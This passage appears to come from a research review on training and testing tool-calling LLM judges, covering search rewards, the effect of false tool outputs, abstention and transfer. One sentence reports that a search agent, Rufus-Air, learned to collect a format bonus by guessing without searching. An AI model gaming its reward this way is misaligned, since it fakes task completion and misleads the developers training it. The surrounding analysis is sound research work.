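| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Questions with a search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for matching the mark | 52.8 | 88.8 |
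| Answer and format only | 52.6 | 99.8 |
| Bonus for any search | 48.8 | 99.6 |
| Penalty for any search | 47.7 | 81.9 |

With no reward for its search decisions, this agent searched on nearly every question, while OpenReward avoided searching. This may be because a pairwise judge can often guess correctly when choosing between two answers, whereas an agent asked to name an unfamiliar building rarely can. Searching therefore gives an agent a larger and more obvious advantage from the start.

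The marks let the agent search on about 11% fewer questions with almost no change in accuracy. They were less useful for raising accuracy, and the result depended on the reward weights. When Yan and colleagues raised the weight on search decisions from 20% to 30% of the reward, average accuracy fell to 49.5%. This drop is larger than the gap between some of their other designs, although they describe the method as robust to such changes.

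The penalty took away 10% of the credit for a correct answer whenever the agent searched. Yan and colleagues argue that this punishes the agent for doing the right thing on questions that need a search. The agent searched less and lost about 5 points of accuracy compared with the version that used the marks. In principle, the penalty should not have deterred necessary searches, because a correct answer after a search still earned far more than a wrong answer without one.

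Rewards for format can also affect tool use. *Rufus-Air* once gave its search agent a bonus for writing its final answer in a box, but removed the bonus because the agent learned to collect it by guessing without searching.

Some agents have good reason to search many times. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, trained one for search engines that may miss a page if the query uses the wrong name for something. Their bonus grows with the number of calls, $N$:

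$$R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005N,\ 0.15) \times R_{\text{acc}}$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for the answer, up to 0.9, so a wrong answer earns no bonus. A fully correct answer gains 0.045 from 10 calls and 0.135 from 30. Further calls are allowed but add nothing. In testing, the finished agent averaged 54.9 calls per question, and a version that kept all its old search results in view averaged 29.5. Nong and colleagues trained both with the same bonus, so their experiments don't show what the bonus contributed. Most judges need far fewer calls, so a bonus for each call would suit them poorly.

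*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (Kang, Shizhe and Hwang, 2026) describes a third pattern, in agents that could use a tool or answer directly. With ordinary GRPO, the agents used tools in about 27% of attempts at the start and between 20% and 35% throughout training. On about 40% of the questions where they tried a tool, every attempt with a tool failed, so they had no successful call to learn from.

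Kang and colleagues address these failures by giving the agent more attempts instead of a bonus. They keep the reasoning before a failed call and have the agent write a new call and continue from there. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy across nine tests by 1.8 points over ordinary GRPO. A judge could use the same method when its first search query is poor, with no extra reward for searching.

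### Comparing verdicts with and without the call

A stricter reward would give credit for a call only if it improved the verdict. OpenReward, TIR-Judge and *ARM-Thinker* don't compare verdicts with and without tools in training. A developer could have the judge attempt each item several times with tools and several times without, then reward its calls for any gain in accuracy and penalise them slightly if there is none.

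Yan and colleagues' marks come close to this, but they record only whether the model fails without tools, not whether a search would help. The researchers checked 200 questions marked as needing search and found that 78.5% did require outside facts. In some of the others, the model had the knowledge but reasoned badly.

Their rule would also fail for a judge that chooses between two answers, because a judge that guesses at random will be right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. A developer could instead require at least seven correct verdicts out of eight. A guessing judge would meet that standard only 3.5% of the time, and a judge with 90% accuracy would meet it 81% of the time.

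The main drawback is the extra compute. Eight extra attempts at each of OpenReward's 27,000 training pairs would add 216,000 trajectories to the roughly 270,000 in its training, although attempts without searches are shorter and need less compute. The results also go out of date as the judge learns to assess more pairs by reading. Repeating the comparison during training would keep them current but require the extra compute again.

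Testing each call separately takes even more compute. Suppose a judge attempts an item eight times and makes two calls per attempt. To test each call, the developer could return to the point just before it, block the call and let the judge finish four times. That adds 64 partial runs for one item, and the estimates are still rough. If the judge is right half the time without the call, the standard error from four runs is 25 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a call that raises accuracy by 10 points. Averaging over many similar items would reduce this error, but it would show only whether a type of call usually helps, not whether a particular call did.

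A compromise that takes less compute is to compare verdicts on a sample of items between rounds of training, and use the results to set the bonus or penalty for each type of item. The developer could wait until the judge has learned to use its tools before adding any penalty. Early in training, clumsy calls may not improve the verdicts, and a penalty could teach the judge to stop calling tools before it has learned to use them well.

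## When the tool output is wrong

A tool call can make a verdict worse if the output is false, irrelevant or easy to misread. The rewards in the previous section do little to prevent this, because they depend on whether the call ran, which tool the judge chose and whether the verdict was right. In several experiments, models usually followed a false output or reference, even when they had reached the right answer without it.

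### How an error reaches the verdict

Suppose a judge has to check an answer that names the city hosting this year's EMNLP, a conference on language processing. A check like this can go wrong in several ways:

- **A poor query.** The judge leaves out the year and finds pages about earlier conferences.
- **A bad page.** The query is good, but the search engine returns an irrelevant page or one with the wrong city.
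- **A misread output.** The right city is on the page, but the judge copies a different one.
- **The wrong test.** When a judge writes code instead of searching, the program may run without errors but test the wrong thing.

*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists similar causes, and adds that unclear documentation can lead a model to misuse a tool.

The conference question comes from Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, who prompted a judge to search the web several times before giving its verdict. They studied 100 cases in which this judge disagreed with most human raters. The judge misunderstood the question and wrote poor queries in 23 cases, and had incomplete evidence in 15.

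A developer can trace such failures with the method in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026). One model compares the pages that the search returned with pages known to contain the answer. If the evidence is missing, another model assesses whether the queries were adequate. The model under test also answers the question again with only the pages known to contain the answer, and once more with irrelevant pages added. If it answers wrongly without the irrelevant pages, that suggests it misread the evidence. The assessment of the queries is less certain because the method doesn't test whether better queries would have found the evidence.

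### How often the evidence has to be right

A simple model with invented numbers shows how reliable a tool has to be. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time alone, 95% of the time with correct evidence and 20% of the time with false evidence. If a share $c$ of its evidence is correct and the rest is false, the tool raises accuracy only when

$$0.95c + 0.20(1-c) > 0.70, \quad \text{so} \quad c > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

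More generally, if the judge's accuracy is $a$ alone, $t$ with correct evidence and $f$ with false evidence, the tool helps when

$$c > \frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

A more accurate judge needs a more reliable tool. The table keeps the same values for $t$ and $f$.

| Accuracy without the tool | Share of evidence that must be correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 90% | 93% |

Some outputs are irrelevant and leave the verdict unchanged, so whether the tool improves accuracy depends only on the ratio of correct to false outputs. For the judge that is right 70% of the time without the tool, correct evidence raises accuracy by 25 points and false evidence lowers it by 50, so correct outputs must be more than twice as common as false ones for the tool to help.

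In the model, the evidence is equally reliable for every question. In practice, a judge probably needs the most help with obscure facts, and searches for those may also return the least reliable pages.

### RewardAgent with and without web search

Peng and colleagues tested both versions of RewardAgent with evidence from the language model's memory and from Google. The scores are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

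| Test | GPT-4o mini, memory | GPT-4o mini, search | Llama, memory | Llama, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (knowledge) | 68.2 | 60.7 | 52.9 | 55.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal pairs | 86.0 | 84.2 | 79.3 | 76.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 60.2 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 49.9 |
| IFBench, 3 or more broken requirements | 78.7 | 68.1 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
| IFBench, 2 broken requirements | 69.2 | 80.5 | 63.9 | 69.2 |
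| IFBench, 1 broken requirement | 78.0 | 76.1 | 67.8 | 67.8 |

The JudgeBench results fit the simple model. Search hurt the stronger version and slightly helped the weaker one, which scored close to chance and so had little room to fall. But search lowered the Llama version's scores on RM-Bench by 3 to 4 points, so the pattern isn't consistent.

Some of these changes are probably noise. IFBench tests whether answers meet requirements such as length, format and keywords, which a web search should rarely affect. Yet the GPT-4o mini version lost about 11 points on one group of IFBench pairs and gained about 11 on another. Either the router often added a needless factuality check, or the system's verdicts vary from run to run. The 7.5-point drop on JudgeBench could therefore be partly due to chance. Peng and colleagues suggest that noisy or irrelevant search results caused the drop, but they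 did not examine those results.

Search worked much better in *SAGE*, where one of the judges was also GPT-4o mini. Badshah and colleagues measured this judge's agreement with human raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it judged its own answers to HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, search raised agreement from 0.38 to 0.70. Search may have worked better partly because the SAGE judge can refine its query after reading the results, whereas RewardAgent does not search again once it has its evidence. On the easier TriviaQA questions, where the judges already did well, search changed accuracy by between −2 and +4 points.

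### Judges that follow the evidence

Li and colleagues tested whether Themis's scores depend on its tool outputs. They took pairs that Themis had judged correctly and altered the tool output so that the right answer became wrong. For a question about the weather in New York, for example, they changed "Sunny" to "Raining", which made "Sunny" the wrong answer. They report, without giving figures, that Themis's accuracy fell only marginally under the new labels, which means its judgments usually changed with the tool output.

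The judge should rely on the weather tool when the tool is right, because it has no other way to know the weather on a particular day. But with that reliance, an error in the weather service will lead to an error in the score. Training did little to teach Themis to discount the tool's output, because the tool drew on the same kind of data as the right answers. Blanking out a few outputs in training prepared it for missing evidence but didn't teach it to handle false evidence.

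*Judges Follow the Reference* (October 2026) found similar behavior in judges that check the values in another model's tool calls, such as a vehicle ID in a car rental request, but call no tools themselves. In one test, the judges read a list with one correct entry and seven wrong ones. The correct entry was either near the top or beyond the point where the text was cut off, while a wrong entry was always visible. The researchers scored four judges on how well they ranked correct values above wrong ones, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. Hiding the correct entry lowered the scores from 92–100 to 40–49, which is below chance because the judges tended to prefer the wrong value they could see.

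In another test, the researchers gave the judges a note stating the expected value, but replaced the correct value with a wrong one. On two benchmarks with mistakes from real models, this made the judges accept correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. The judges also got many verdicts wrong that they had gotten right without the note.

In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer because of a false tool output. They asked models 542 factual questions without a tool, then asked each one again with a tool output they knew to be right or wrong. When shown a wrong output, four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases, and a model with 70 billion parameters did so in 21%. When the smaller models' own answers were wrong,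 they followed a correct output in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases.

Two annotators read 120 responses that followed a wrong tool output and found none that mentioned the conflict. A developer who reads only the final explanation therefore could not tell that the model originally had the right answer.

These models answered questions instead of judging answers, but their results suggest that 20% is a reasonable guess for the simple model's accuracy with false evidence. A judge that is right 70% of the time on its own would be right only about 12% of the time with false evidence if it kept 17.1% of its correct verdicts and corrected none of its wrong ones. It would then need correct evidence about 70% of the time.

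Corrupted outputs also lowered the scores of tool-using agents the most in *ToolRobustBench* (2026). Seven models averaged 0.979 on undisturbed tasks but 0.455 when their tool outputs were corrupted or incomplete. Changes to the tool's interface lowered their scores less.

### When a judge's own knowledge wins

Judges can also reject evidence that they have been told to use. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges to grade answers against a supplied reference, then replaced the reference with a false one. The replacement was either random (another answer of the same type from the dataset) or plausible (a believable mistake written by GPT-5). The judges still had to accept answers that matched the reference and reject the others. The table shows the fall in accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions.

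| Judge | Fall with a random reference (points) | Fall with a plausible reference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The judges often rejected an answer that matched the false reference because it contradicted what they had learned in training. This effect almost disappeared when the false reference agreed with a judge's mistaken belief. It was also small on questions about fast-changing facts, where the judges probably had weaker beliefs.

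These results fit the other studies better than they first seem to. A judge is more likely to reject evidence that is absurd or contradicts a well-known fact, and more likely to accept a believable error about recent or obscure facts, which are also the ones it most often needs to look up.

The form of the evidence matters too. When Varlamov and colleagues presented the same wrong value as a retrieved passage instead of a tool output, Qwen2.5-7B followed it 35 points less often. Three of the other four models showed no clear change.

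GPT-5's small losses show that it follows grading instructions well, but not that it can detect a false reference, because this test counted following the false reference as correct. A judge with a search tool has a harder job, since it must follow good evidence and reject bad evidence without being told which is which.

Prompting did not solve the problem for GPT-4o. With random references, its score on SciQ fell by 48.7 points. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced the fall to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the fall to 66.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning did help when the references were plausible.

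### Checking code that runs but is wrong

TIR-Judge's programs rarely contain syntax errors, but this is weak evidence that they test the right thing. For example, a program that passes every answer can run without errors but can't catch a wrong answer.

A better measure counts both kinds of wrong result. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic checks and use the measure

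$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that a check accepts and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. A perfect check has a $J$ of 1, and a check that carries no information has a $J$ of 0. In one study of MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a $J$ of about 0.50.

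Tests written by language models can be much worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the tests that models wrote for software repairs were defective and rejected the reference solution. Those tests covered large software projects, so the rate is probably lower for tests of a program that counts letters.

Tests written by people also let errors through. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programs that earned a reward for passing a standard set of tests. Of the rewarded attempts, 8.82% failed a stricter set. The researchers confirmed that about 48% of these failures came from wrong code, which amounts to roughly 4% of all rewarded attempts. The other failures had causes such as a faulty test in the stricter set or a time limit.

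When a check fails, people may blame the answer first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its benchmark's checks, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, the developers had initially blamed the model under test. A judge could easily make the same mistake. TIR-Judge blamed the answer when its own program failed to recognise a numbered list in bold type.

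The judge may not see the faulty test. In Findeis and colleagues' system, the model that picks the better answer receives only the code interpreter's final conclusion, so it can't tell whether the test behind that conclusion was sound.

*FlyCatcher* (2026), a tool that generates checks for Java programs, screens each check before using it. It rejects any check without an assertion, which is a statement that must be true for the program to pass. It also runs the program's existing tests with the new check in place and sends any failures back to the language model for repair.

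A judge could similarly test its program on small examples. Before checking whether a letter contains at least 40 Os, for instance, it could run the program on one text with exactly 40 Os and another with 39. This would catch a program that mistakenly requires more than 40.

Such examples won't help if the judge misunderstood the request, because they will reflect the same misunderstanding. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies this problem in programming tasks with a false statement in the prompt. In some experiments, the model that writes the tests also receives the false statement. In others, it receives only the original task, so disagreement between its tests and the program can serve as a warning.

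### Comparing several sources

If a judge checks several sources, one false page has less influence, as long as the sources don't share the same error. Suppose each of three sources is right 80% of the time. The majority is right 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if two of them copied the third.

The wording of the query also matters, because a judge that searches for an answer's own claim may find a page that repeats it, even if it is false. *Judges Follow the Reference* tested a version of this problem by adding, for each of 59 wrong values, passages from the earlier conversation that contained it. Three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of the wrong values, while the largest judge accepted only 2.

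SAGE partly avoids this by writing its first query from the question alone. It then summarises up to three search results, notes what is missing and searches again. Its main results compare repeated search with no search, so they don't show how much the later searches contributed.

### Training on false outputs

Training can teach a model to resist false outputs, but may also make it distrust its tools. Varlamov and colleagues trained four models on equal numbers of correct and false outputs. The target was the output when it was correct and the right answer when it was false. The table shows results before and after supervised training, as percentages of the relevant questions. The questions differ slightly between the two measurements.

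| Model | Kept a correct answer against a false output | Followed a correct output | Declined to answer after a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 → 31.6 | 93.1 → 92.8 | 84.4 → 70.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 → 26.9 | 86.3 → 91.8 | 99.5 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 → 3.3 | 91.8 → 97.7 | 80.6 → 77.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9 → 53.4 | 86.0 → 57.9 | 73.9 → 16.2 |

Llama and Gemma got better at resisting false outputs without losing their ability to use correct ones. Mistral improved most against false outputs, and a developer who measured only that would have picked it, but it improved mainly because it ignored the tool more often. Qwen became more likely to accept the tool's outputs.

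Warnings in the prompt had similar drawbacks. When told that the tool might be unreliable, Llama kept its correct answers 13 percentage points more often. But it followed correct tool outputs 7 points less often, and it was 61 points less likely to decline to answer after a tool error.

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) offers some support for training in deliberately disturbed environments. Under one type of disturbance, a 3-billion-parameter agent trained this way lost 18 points of accuracy, while two 8-billion-parameter agents from other groups lost 34 and 36. The agents' training also differed in other ways, so training with disturbances may not explain the whole gap.

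The false tool outputs used to train a judge should be ones it can detect. If a developer changes the humidity reported for Sydney and provides no other source, the judge can't tell that the number is false, and the example teaches it only to distrust the weather service. A second source with the correct humidity would give the judge a number to compare with the false one.

### Abstaining when the evidence is unclear

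A judge can also decline to give a verdict. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, let a judge search only when it is unsure, and abstain if it is still unsure afterwards. They measure uncertainty from the probability $p$ that the model gives to one of two verdicts:

$$U = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

$U$ is about 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.20 when $p$ is 0.95. The judge accepts its initial verdict if $U$ is below one threshold. Otherwise it searches the web, judges again and accepts the new verdict if $U$ is below a second threshold.

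The researchers set the thresholds using about 1,000 labelled answers per dataset. They chose the pair that accepted the most verdicts while keeping the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate below a limit. With a limit of 20%, for example, a pair with 80 errors in 500 accepted verdicts would pass because the bound is about 19%. With 90 errors, the bound is about 21%, and the pair would fail.

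In one test with a 20% error limit, Qwen3-8B accepted 7% of its verdicts on Natural Questions without search and 82% with it. With a 10% limit, it accepted 2% even with search. Searching lowered the judge's confidence in 14% to 29% of cases, and the second threshold allowed it to abstain on many of these. Three months later, more than half of the pages in the search results were different on the two datasets tested, but the error rates stayed below the limits.

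The thresholds limit the average error rate on questions like those in the labelled set. This limit is not guaranteed if someone plants false pages or the questions move to a new subject. A convincing false page can also raise the judge's confidence, causing it to give a wrong verdict instead of abstaining.

### Showing the evidence to a second judge

A second judge adds little if it reads the same false page and makes the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

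In *Judges Follow the Reference*, the second model reads the full history without seeing the proposed value, then writes down the value it expects and where that value comes from. The original judge compares the proposed value with this note. In the test with the hidden entry, the notes raised all four judges' scores from chance or below to more than 98.

Hiding the proposed value from the second model made its notes more independent. When the model could see a wrong value, it named that value as the correct one up to six times as often. The second model's ability also mattered. On one benchmark, the largest judge scored 78.9 without notes, 88.6 with notes from an 8-billion-parameter model and 95.1 with notes from a 27-billion-parameter model.

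A tool-calling judge could use the same arrangement if another model, given only the question, searched for the answer. But if both models find the same false page, the note will repeat the page's error and the judge will probably follow it. *Judges Follow the Reference* therefore recommends that a person, or a check that doesn't depend on the judge, review any high-stakes tool call.

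## Testing whether calls are well chosen and whether the skill transfers

A developer can test whether a judge calls its tools at the right times by running it on the same comparisons with tools forbidden, with a call required, and with the choice left to the judge. Wu and colleagues did this for models that answer questions. Repeating the test on unfamiliar material shows whether the calling policy transfers. Published tests of trained judges mostly report accuracy alone, which gives only indirect evidence about the timing of calls or about transfer.

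### Three runs of the same judge

In the forbidden run, the developer removes the tool and deletes every mention of it from the instructions. If the instructions still offer a tool that no longer responds, the judge may waste effort on failed calls, which will make its score without tools look too low. In the forced run, the software accepts a verdict only after at least one call. The free run uses the normal instructions. Everything else should stay the same across the three runs, including the order of the answers.

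Suppose a judge evaluates 1,000 pairs and gets 700 right with its tools forbidden. Forcing it to call rescues 150 verdicts that were wrong and spoils 50 that were right. In the free run, it calls on 400 pairs, including 120 of the 150 where the tool helps and 20 of the 50 where it does harm. (All these figures are invented.)

| Effect of a call on the verdict | Pairs | Judge called | Judge did not call |
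|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong becomes right | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Right becomes wrong | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Right either way | 650 | 180 | 470 |
| Wrong either way | 150 | 80 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

The judge skipped 30 calls that would have corrected its verdict. Of its 400 calls, 260 made no difference and 20 turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

Accuracy in the free run is the accuracy without tools, plus the share of pairs that the judge's calls rescued ($u$), minus the share they spoiled ($h$):

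$$A_{\text{free}} = A_{\text{forbidden}} + u - h = 0.70 + 0.12 - 0.02 = 0.80$$

The forced run also scores 80%, because 700 + 150 − 50 = 800, so accuracy alone can't distinguish this judge from one that calls its tool every time. The free run called the tool on 4 pairs for each extra correct verdict, while the forced run called it on 10.

A perfect calling policy would score 85%, so the judge loses 5 points by choosing the wrong pairs to call on. RewardAgent's router similarly scored below the oracle setting. A judge that called on 400 pairs at random would, on average, rescue 60 wrong verdicts, spoil 20 correct ones and score 74%. Our judge rescues twice as many but spoils just as many. It is therefore better than chance at calling when it needs help, but not at avoiding calls that will mislead it. Wu and colleagues' classifiers similarly predicted need better than utility.

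### Allowing for chance

A language model can give different verdicts on the same pair from one run to the next. Suppose the judge guesses on 200 of the 1,000 pairs and the tool has no effect. Two runs will then disagree on about 100 pairs, and the tool will seem to have rescued half of those verdicts and spoiled the other half. Chance alone could therefore account for all 50 spoiled verdicts in the earlier example and a third of the rescues.

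Running the judge twice with tools forbidden shows how large this effect is. A developer can also set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most likely token each time. Wu and colleagues did this with the open models they tested, but GPT-5.5 didn't offer that setting. Even at temperature 0, the extra text from a tool call can change a judgment that was close to a guess, in either direction, so it is safer to run each condition several times and compare the averages.

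The test also needs enough pairs. With 150 rescued verdicts, the standard error on the judge's 80% catch rate is about 3 percentage points. If the test had only 150 pairs and the same share were rescued, it would have about 22 rescued verdicts, and the standard error would be over 8 points.

A drop in calls doesn't by itself show that a policy has improved. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduces When2Tool, an agent benchmark whose 18 environments mix tasks that need a tool with tasks that don't. Prompts that discouraged unnecessary calls also suppressed necessary ones. The paper's method cut calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy, while the best alternative with similar accuracy cut them by 4.2%.

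None of the papers on Themis, OpenReward, TIR-Judge and ARM-Thinker reports all three runs. *ARM-Thinker* comes closest, comparing forbidden tool use with free tool use.

### ARMBench-VL

ARM-Thinker introduces ARMBench-VL, which tests judges on 1,499 items that should require a tool. The items fall into three groups. The figures for photographs assume that 295 items the paper lists only as "pairs" have two answers each.

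| Task | Source | Items | One answer | Two answers | Four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details in photographs | V*Bench, VisualProbe | 550 | 0 | 458 | 92 |
| Long documents | MMLongBench-Doc | 460 | 173 | 287 | 0 |
| Written instructions | MM-IFEval | 489 | 489 | 0 | 0 |

In one document item, the question is which marketing channel led to the most sales. One answer is paid search and the other is direct visits, and the judge has to find page 16 to confirm that direct visits is correct. In an instruction item, the task is to write a story of 120 to 150 words about a patio, and the judge has to decide whether a single answer meets the limit.

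With its tools off, the trained judge scores 59.2%, well above the roughly 49% expected from guessing, so a fair number of the items don't strictly require a tool.

The more informative comparison is how much each model gained or lost when it could use tools. The table gives the change in percentage points on ARMBench-VL and on three tests in which the model answers questions about detailed images.

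| Test | Untrained model | ARM-Thinker |
|---|---|---|
| ARMBench-VL | −1.8 | +5.4 |
| V* | −25.1 | +4.2 |
| HRBench 4K | −9.0 | +3.5 |
| HRBench 8K | −12.8 | +3.2 |

Training turned a loss into a gain on all four tests, which is good evidence that ARM-Thinker learned something about using tools beyond becoming a better judge in general. The result doesn't separate learning *when* to call from learning *how* to call, because the untrained model may have cropped the wrong part of the image at the right time.

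ARMBench-VL scores only the verdict. A gain of 5.4 points is a net gain of about 80 correct verdicts. The tools might have corrected 80 verdicts and made none wrong, or corrected 200 and made 120 wrong. Because the developers chose items that should need a tool, a judge that called one on every item would lose few points. Testing whether a judge skips unnecessary calls would require similar items that it can settle by looking.

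### Transfer to new prompts

A calling policy can transfer to new prompts, new types of task, new judging formats or new tools. Most benchmarks change more than one of these at once, so this section groups them by the main change.

Li and colleagues tested Themis on 150 pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. They compared it with two conventional reward models, before and after training all three on 500 examples from the new source.

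| Reward model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, BERT-Large | 51.66 | 52.50 |
| Conventional, Vicuna-7B | 35.78 | 65.83 |
| Themis | 55.00 | 70.00 |

Themis's first score, 55%, is close to chance. A judge that guessed on every pair would score at least that high more than 10% of the time. The number of pairs is also uncertain, because 55% of 150 is 82.5, which is not a whole number. Most of the scores would be consistent with a set of 120 pairs.

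The conventional Vicuna model is a poor baseline here. Its score of 35.78% is well below chance, so it had probably learned cues from the original data that favored the worse reply in ordinary chat. After the extra training, Themis led the Vicuna model by only about 4 points, or five or six pairs. Li and colleagues conclude that Themis extrapolates well with a little extra data, but they don't report how often it called a tool on these pairs. Few chat replies need a calculator or a weather service, so the result is weak evidence about its calling policy.

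Hu and colleagues tested OpenReward on two existing benchmarks of answer pairs, PandaLM and RewardBench. RewardBench's answers average 93 tokens, compared with about 600 in OpenReward's own test sets. The last column gives Xu and colleagues' measurements of two of the same judges.

| Judge (7 billion parameters) | Training examples | PandaLM | RewardBench | RewardBench, measured by Xu et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
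| OpenReward | 27,000 | 79.42 | 77.66 | – |
| RRM | 420,000 | 77.74 | 78.54 | 82.2 |
| JudgeLRM | 100,000 | 72.37 | 74.45 | – |
| RM-R1 | 72,000 | 72.71 | 68.34 | 85.2 |

OpenReward stayed reasonably accurate on shorter, more varied answers, and it was trained on far less data than its rivals. But its average is only 0.4 points above that of RRM, which uses no tools. The ranking on RewardBench also depends on who ran the test. Hu and colleagues put OpenReward 9 points ahead of RM-R1, but Xu and colleagues' figure for RM-R1 would put it 7.5 points ahead of OpenReward. The two scores for RM-R1 differ by 17 points, which is too much to be noise, so at least one team's set-up must have affected the result.

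Hu and colleagues suggest that OpenReward's lead is smaller on RewardBench because some competing models were trained on data similar to the benchmark's. They found substantial overlap for JudgeLRM and RM-R1, and very little for OpenReward. But RM-R1 had the lowest RewardBench score in their table, so the overlap can't have helped it much.

Three volunteers also rated the models' written judgments on a scale from 1 to 3, using 30 cases from each of the five test sets. For factual accuracy, OpenReward averaged 2.83, compared with 2.47 for DeepSeek-V3.1 without tools and 1.73 for RM-R1. Search evidence may have improved OpenReward's explanations, but these averages combine the two new benchmarks with the three test sets that resemble its training data, so they don't show how accurate its explanations were on the new benchmarks alone.

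### Transfer to new types of task

TIR-Judge offers the clearest evidence that the training mixture matters. Xu and colleagues found that judges trained only on chat or only on reasoning transferred poorly to other tasks, while a judge trained on both generalised better. They attribute the poor transfer largely to a shortage of items that need a tool. That explanation is plausible for the chat-only judge, but the reasoning-only judge should have had plenty of practice with Python. It may have done badly on other tasks because it had no practice in judging tone or safety. The paper reports these results only in a chart, without exact figures.

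The text-only version of TIR-Judge did worse than the version with Python on reasoning but slightly better on the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench. Needless calls may explain why the judge with Python did slightly worse on chat and safety. But if Xu and colleagues used their separate no-tool instructions for these items, the judge could not call Python, and the difference must have come from training.

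That loss is relative to another trained judge. Compared with the untrained Qwen3-8B, TIR-Judge-Zero improved in every part of RM-Bench:

| Part of RM-Bench | Qwen3-8B, no tools | Qwen3-8B, Python | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 78.6 | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| Mathematics | 82.9 | 82.4 | 91.9 |
| Programming | 61.6 | 60.8 | 69.0 |
| Safety | 88.6 | 88.3 | 93.9 |

The 5-point gain on safety is unlikely to have come from running code, so training must also have improved how the judge reads answers. Some of the gain on mathematics and programming probably has the same cause.

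The same judge beat untrained Qwen3-8B without tools on IFBench by 7.6 points in pairwise judging and 10.9 in pointwise judging. Many of IFBench's requirements differ from those in the judge's training data, and Xu and colleagues present this result as evidence of strong generalisation. But they don't report separate results for requirements that a program can check and those it can't. The judge may have gained mostly by writing new checks for the former or by reading more carefully for the latter.

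TIR-Judge scored low on the factuality part of RewardBench 2 (64.8%, compared with 82.7% for Claude Opus 4), but so did Gemini 2.5 Flash (65.7%) and GPT-4o (56.8%). A judge that chose its calls well would seldom use Python for these items, but Xu and colleagues don't report how often TIR-Judge did.

When ARM-Thinker answered questions itself, it averaged 76.5% on four tests with detailed images, 9.6 points more than the untrained model without tools. On V* and HRBench, which make up three of the four, most of the gain didn't depend on the cropping tool.

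The model gained an average of 4.2 points on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and logic. Nearly four-fifths of that gain came from two tests, WeMath (+10.9) and LogicVista (+8.7), while scores on MathVision and MathVerse rose by only 0.5 points each. The developers think that practice in finding errors improved the model's reasoning. That may be right, but reasoning is a different skill from deciding when to call a tool.

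Li and colleagues tried something similar with Themis, which scored each option in a multiple-choice question and picked the highest. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Themis scored 36.8% and the conventional Vicuna model 30.7%. On a set of trick questions built on puns and odd logic, Themis scored 73.3% and the Vicuna model 68.0%. Both models were trained on the same pairs, so the tools and written reasoning probably helped, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

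### Transfer to new judging formats

TIR-Judge trained on pointwise, pairwise and listwise items, so none of its tests used a completely new format. But its training data had no listwise items on safety or helpfulness, and RewardBench 2 tests safety in that format. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B scored 82.7% on those safety items and the 4-billion-parameter version scored 62.9%, where guessing among four answers would score 25%. The larger judge seems to have combined a familiar format with a familiar subject fairly well. However, the untrained model may already have been able to do this, and Xu and colleagues don't give a listwise score for it.

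*ARM-Thinker* describes its training data as pairs, while 662 of the ARMBench-VL items show the judge a single answer and 92 show it four. The judge also improved on RewardBench 2, which offers four text answers. These results suggest that the judge can handle new formats, but some of its training examples may have had only one answer, and the paper doesn't break down the ARMBench-VL scores by format.

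OpenReward made only pairwise choices in training and testing. A developer could test format transfer by training a judge on pairs and then running the forbidden, forced and free tests with single answers. The calling policy might well change, because the judge could no longer find an obvious fact to look up by noticing where two answers contradict each other.

### Transfer to new tools

No published test seems to give a trained judge a tool it did not train with. The papers on Themis, OpenReward, TIR-Judge and ARM-Thinker all test judges with the same tools used in training.

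ARM-Thinker's instruction checks come closest to testing transfer, because its reinforcement learning included no items for them. But the judge had already been trained on demonstrations of how to call these tools. Those demonstrations came from MM-IFEngine, the project that also produced the MM-IFEval test items.

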